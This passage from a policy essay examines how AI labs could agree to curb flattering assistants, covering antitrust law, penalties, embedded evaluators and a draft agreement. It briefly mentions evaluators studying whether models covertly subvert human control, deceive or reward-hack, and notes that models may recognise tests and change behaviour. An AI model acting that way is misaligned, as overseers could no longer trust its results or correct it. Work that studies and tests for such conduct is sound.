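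Joint funding adds a product to the market instead of removing one. It may also benefit from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses. But the act excludes most agreements about how the partners market or provide their own products, so it would protect work on a joint fact-checker more readily than a promise to build the fact-checker into every assistant.

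The same act protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part. To be protected, an organisation must have an open and balanced process, which a club of six labs might lack. The content of the standard matters as well. A common format for citations is like the carmakers' filler neck, but a standard for how every model answers a disputed question affects the product itself. If the labs promised to follow it, a court might treat it as a limit on features.

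It's uncertain whether a court would hold a joint limit on features illegal per se. Felstead notes that judges hesitate to do so when they have little experience with a type of agreement. The Supreme Court at least briefly weighed the Indiana dentists' refusal to provide X-rays rather than condemning it automatically. A common default that users could switch off would be easier to defend than a ban, because anyone who wanted a flattering assistant could still have one. The labs would have the best chance if they could show that customers were being misled about accuracy and that publishing scores had not corrected this.

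A common ban on advertising looks worse because it would stop rivals from selling something. Businesses that wanted to advertise in chatbots could sue over a clear loss, and users of free versions might be worse off too. The broadcasters' case leaves some doubt about whether labs could agree to limit the number of advertisements, since the judge wanted a trial on that point. An agreement to label advertisements and keep them separate from answers would be much safer than either, because advertisers could still buy space and users could see what was paid for.

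## What would make an agreement last?

A lawful agreement can still fail. In earlier cases, companies signed terms too vague to break, or kept precise ones that required little. Labs feared moving first, faced almost no consequences for backing out, and changed their products faster than anyone could check them. Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy, but some of the remedies conflict.

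### Terms that a tester can prove false

Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. The paper applies this method to safety, but labs' claims about product direction could be tested the same way if they were specific enough. "Our assistant helps people think critically" is too vague to falsify. A lab could instead claim that when its assistant hears the same quarrel from each side, it backs whoever is asking in fewer than 10% of cases, which a tester could disprove in an afternoon if it were false.

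Because the second claim is precise, it covers quarrels but leaves out bad poems and bad business plans. A lab under pressure will let its standards slip in areas that nobody measures.

The tester also has to examine the product people use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that the software around a model can change the results a great deal. An assistant's hidden instructions and memory of past conversations may make it more flattering than the model alone.

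Frequent tests make a breach hard to hide for long. In-depth reviews are too slow to expose one quickly. METR's review of the risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. A monthly automated test could still miss an episode as short as the flattering GPT-4o update, but it would catch a lasting change.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, so an agreement needs fixed dates for revising them. The tester should be free to replace questions at any time. Looser limits should take effect only after a delay. Otherwise, a lab could relax a limit just as it starts to restrict what the lab can do, as Anthropic did with its security standard.

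### Letting nobody go first

A threshold agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of firms has signed. A lab that signs early doesn't have to change its products until enough rivals join, so it can't lose users by being first.

The lab described earlier, with 100 million users, would lose 8 million if it alone stopped flattering people, but only 2 million if every lab stopped. If the extra loss of 6 million shrinks in proportion to s, the share of rivals' users that the agreement covers, the lab loses 2 + 6(1 − s) million. If it values the trust and goodwill from joining as much as 4 million users, it will want s to be at least two-thirds before it joins. The threshold should therefore be based on users instead of signatures, since six small labs could sign and still lose users to ChatGPT.

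Even with a threshold, a lab may prefer to stay out once the others have reached two-thirds without it, so that it can win over the users they annoy. Raising the threshold until every large lab's signature is necessary would solve that, because there would be no agreement if one stayed out, but it would also give each large lab a veto.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had this problem. It could take effect only once industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

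### How large a penalty must be

Suppose breaking the agreement gains a lab 6 in a quarter, as in the earlier two-lab example, and the tester catches half of all breaches. Each breach then loses the lab half the penalty on average, so the penalty must be at least 12 to deter a lab that ignores the future.

The penalty needed to deter a lab from breaking the agreement is its gain from doing so divided by the chance of detection. Here the penalty is 12, which is more than the 10 the lab earns in a quarter by complying, and a group of companies is unlikely to collect that much from a member. A smaller penalty will deter a lab that cares about later quarters, because that lab also loses if the agreement collapses.

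Better testing is a cheaper way to deter breaches. In the table below, the lab gains 2 a month from breaching the agreement, and each monthly test is as likely to catch a breach as each quarterly test.

| Chance of catching a breach | Minimum penalty with quarterly tests | Minimum penalty with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 8 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 2.2 |

Testers also make mistakes. If they catch a cheating lab 50% of the time but wrongly accuse a compliant one 5% of the time, cheating raises a lab's chance of a penalty by only 45 percentage points. The minimum penalty for quarterly tests then rises from 12 to 13.3, and a compliant lab can expect to lose about 0.67 a quarter to false accusations.

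There is good reason to stage the penalties for breaking an agreement. A lab might first get a private notice and a month to fix the fault, then a public finding, then a financial loss, and finally expulsion. OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, and a heavy fine for a first offence would have given it a reason to argue instead of fixing the model. But a warning with no penalty also lets a cynical lab break the agreement for a month and keep what it gains, so each lab should get only one such warning a year.

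### Evaluators inside the labs

The most ambitious outside monitoring at AI labs so far concerns safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team that started working in Anthropic's offices in October has access similar to what the company's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

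In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can see that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

METR's main findings appeared on 5 November. Its staff had done the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

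METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to say so, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that there is a large gap and roughly where it is.

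METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under Anthropic's older terms, which gave the company a veto, and nothing was redacted. But they relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Evaluators who see more secrets will probably face more redactions, even when their formal rights are stronger.

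OpenAI's agreements of mid-November are narrower. Its four assessors each have their own subject.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
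- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model games its training signal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

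Transluce says its access isn't comparable to the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential. Because Apollo had that right, outsiders learned within weeks that OpenAI had given assessors less access than Altman promised.

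Neither lab's arrangement covers the epistemic qualities of its products, such as whether they are well calibrated, cite sources soundly and avoid flattering users. Transluce's work on deception and manipulation comes closest, but it mainly concerns the quality of OpenAI's internal tests. A model that flatters users by praising every business plan could still pass a test for deception.

A tester of epistemic support would need much less from the labs. It could open an ordinary account, ask questions and publish the answers, and a lab could hardly call those answers confidential. Inside access would still help it find out a few things, such as whether a lab trains on users' approval or serves a friendlier version to subscribers who seem about to leave.

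Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let METR test their most capable internal models during the same month, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any of them could withdraw or redact material. Companies may need that freedom when they expose unreleased models, but this reason doesn't apply to a test of public products.

A harder problem is keeping evaluators independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it and back them with the threat of enormous fines. An evaluator paid a fifth of what the lab employees at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job at the lab. Karpf expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

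METR's critical findings are some evidence against this. Money for outside testing is evidently available, since METR's *Updates* page reports funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Testers who need only a public account are harder to shut out, because a lab would have to find them among its customers.

### Enforcement from outside

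American law on deceptive claims can make a precise promise enforceable. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the detector was 53% accurate when tested on general writing. A lab would run the same risk if it advertised a flattery score its assistant didn't meet, but probably not if it said only that the assistant "helps you think."

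The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order that follows. States can often go further. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 100,000 misled subscribers as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others that sycophantic and delusional answers might already break state law. They asked for outside audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval.

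Karpf, citing the former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the agency could do much more with its existing powers. But the law on deceptive claims mostly punishes labs that promise something specific, so a cautious lawyer will advise promising less. Companies did promise less when the EU's disinformation code was about to gain legal weight. Labs therefore need some reward for being specific, which buyers can provide.

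Governments are large buyers, and the US government already has a purchasing rule about epistemic qualities. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, admit uncertainty and stay ideologically neutral. Agencies must also write contracts that charge the vendor for removing a model that breaks the terms. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, so the buyer's politics are part of the definition of neutrality. A school system could avoid much of this problem by requiring only that a vendor publish its scores on an independent test.

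A private customer can write a similar term into its contract. Suppose a hospital group pays $240 a year for each of 10,000 staff accounts and gets a 10% rebate if the assistant misses its published target. A miss would cost the lab $240,000, and the customer wouldn't have to prove that anyone was deceived. But individual users, who most need protection from flattery, can't negotiate their contracts.

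None of these methods does much about a rival that makes no promises and sells to the public, but legislation can. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July, that will require developers of leading models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. It takes effect in January 2028 and applies whether or not a company has signed anything, but it would not cover a small companion app. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots does cover small companies, but it deals with disclosure and self-harm, not flattery.

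### Would a voluntary agreement delay the law?

The hopeful view is that voluntary terms prepare the way for legislation. They produce tests, people who know how to run them, and figures on what compliance costs. They can also lead companies to support a law, since a lab that already bears a burden would like its rivals to bear it too. In safety, a law has already followed voluntary promises. In 2025 California required large developers to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, which the leading labs had already promised to do in Seoul. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

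But an agreement can give politicians an excuse to wait. In 2011 four American agencies proposed nutrition guidelines for food advertised to children. The food industry announced its own criteria within months, and the agencies never finished their guidelines.

Whether an agreement lasts depends largely on whether legislators can see the evidence. On 27 November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted version or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic had good commercial reasons, and it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But a parliament that wants to write a law on the subject has little of the evidence behind those conclusions.

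An agreement that required every score to be published would be far more useful to legislators than one that relied on private audits. It should also have an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide openly whether to renew it, replace it with a law or let it lapse.

### A sample agreement

The numbers in the draft below are invented. Each lab chooses its own target for flattery, because a common limit would be legally risky in the United States. The labs' shared duties are to take the test and accept the results.

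1. **Measure.** Each month the tester describes 1,000 everyday disputes to every signatory's assistant twice, once from each side. The flattery score is the percentage of disputes in which the assistant backs the person asking both times. The tester also asks 1,000 factual questions and calculates a Brier score.
2. **Targets.** Each lab separately chooses the highest flattery score it will allow. The tester reveals all the targets on the day the agreement takes effect. A lab may lower its target at any time and raise it after 90 days' public notice.
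3. **Tester.** A non-profit runs the tests through ordinary accounts, on default settings. Its staff hold no shares in any lab. The signatories fund it three years in advance and can't withdraw the money.
4. **Entry.** The agreement binds nobody until labs serving two-thirds of the weekly users of general assistants have signed. If their share stays below two-thirds for six months, any signatory may leave on 30 days' notice.
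5. **Publication.** The tester publishes every score within 14 days. No lab may delay or redact a score, but it may attach a reply.
6. **Breaches.** A lab that misses its target has 30 days to fix the fault. A second miss within a year costs it a deposit, held by the tester and worth 7 in the units used above. A third ends its membership.
7. **Exit and revision.** A lab may leave on 180 days' public notice, and testing continues until then. The signatories review the terms every six months. The agreement expires after two years unless they renew it.

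The draft excuses a lab's first miss because some misses will happen by chance. If an assistant's true flattery score is 10%, a sample of 1,000 disputes gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A lab with a target of 12% would then miss it by chance in about 2% of months. Over a year, it has roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one accidental miss, but only about a 2% chance of two.

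Labs could choose lax targets, as food companies did when they wrote their own advertising criteria. But in this case everyone would see the targets next to the actual scores, and a hospital or school system could refuse to buy from the worst labs.

### How the sample agreement could fail

**Gaming the measure.** A lab could train its model on the test questions if it got hold of them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, partly to keep test sets secret. The tester should therefore retire each question after one or two uses. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo and OpenAI have found that this awareness changes how models behave, so the disputes should read like real conversations, perhaps ones donated by users.

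Secrecy wouldn't stop a cruder trick. A lab could score zero for flattery by making its assistant never take sides, or always side against the user. The tester could publish how often assistants do each, but the labs would find other tricks. The draft also measures flattery only in disputes, so a lab could let its assistant keep overpraising people's novels. Occasional tests on unannounced subjects would help, without counting towards the target. This part of the agreement looks weak but repairable, provided the tester can change the test without the labs' permission.

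**A rival that won't sign can make a member want to leave.** With two-thirds of the market covered, the lab in the earlier example loses 4 million users, which is exactly what it thinks joining is worth. If the outsider grows until the agreement covers only half of rivals' users, the loss rises to 5 million and the lab will want to leave, which Clause 4 lets it do without cheating.

The tester can also test companies outside the agreement, since it needs only an account, although their terms of service may forbid automated testing. A published score might embarrass a large company such as Meta. It would have little effect on a companion app whose customers want flattery, and only legislation would change what that app sells.

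Suppose a rival's new model takes 15% of a signatory's users in a month, and the signatory wants to win them back with a friendlier assistant. It can give notice and raise its target after 90 days. If it breaks its promise at once instead, it gains 2 a month, or 6 over those 90 days, but it has a 90% chance of losing its deposit of 7, an expected loss of 6.3. Waiting is therefore slightly better.

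That margin is too small for a real crisis. If the lost users were worth twice as much, the lab would gain 12 by cheating, and the deposit would have to be more than 13. Few labs would deposit that much in advance. Lawsuits over falsely advertising a target might make up the difference, but they would take years, and a lab that fears for its survival won't be thinking about them.

The draft agreement would probably survive a bad quarter but not a collapse. It might also fall apart once the biggest lab gave notice, because the others would expect to lose users by staying and would give notice too. The tests would be easier to save than the promises, because a tester with three years' funding in reserve and a few ordinary user accounts could keep publishing scores for labs that had left.
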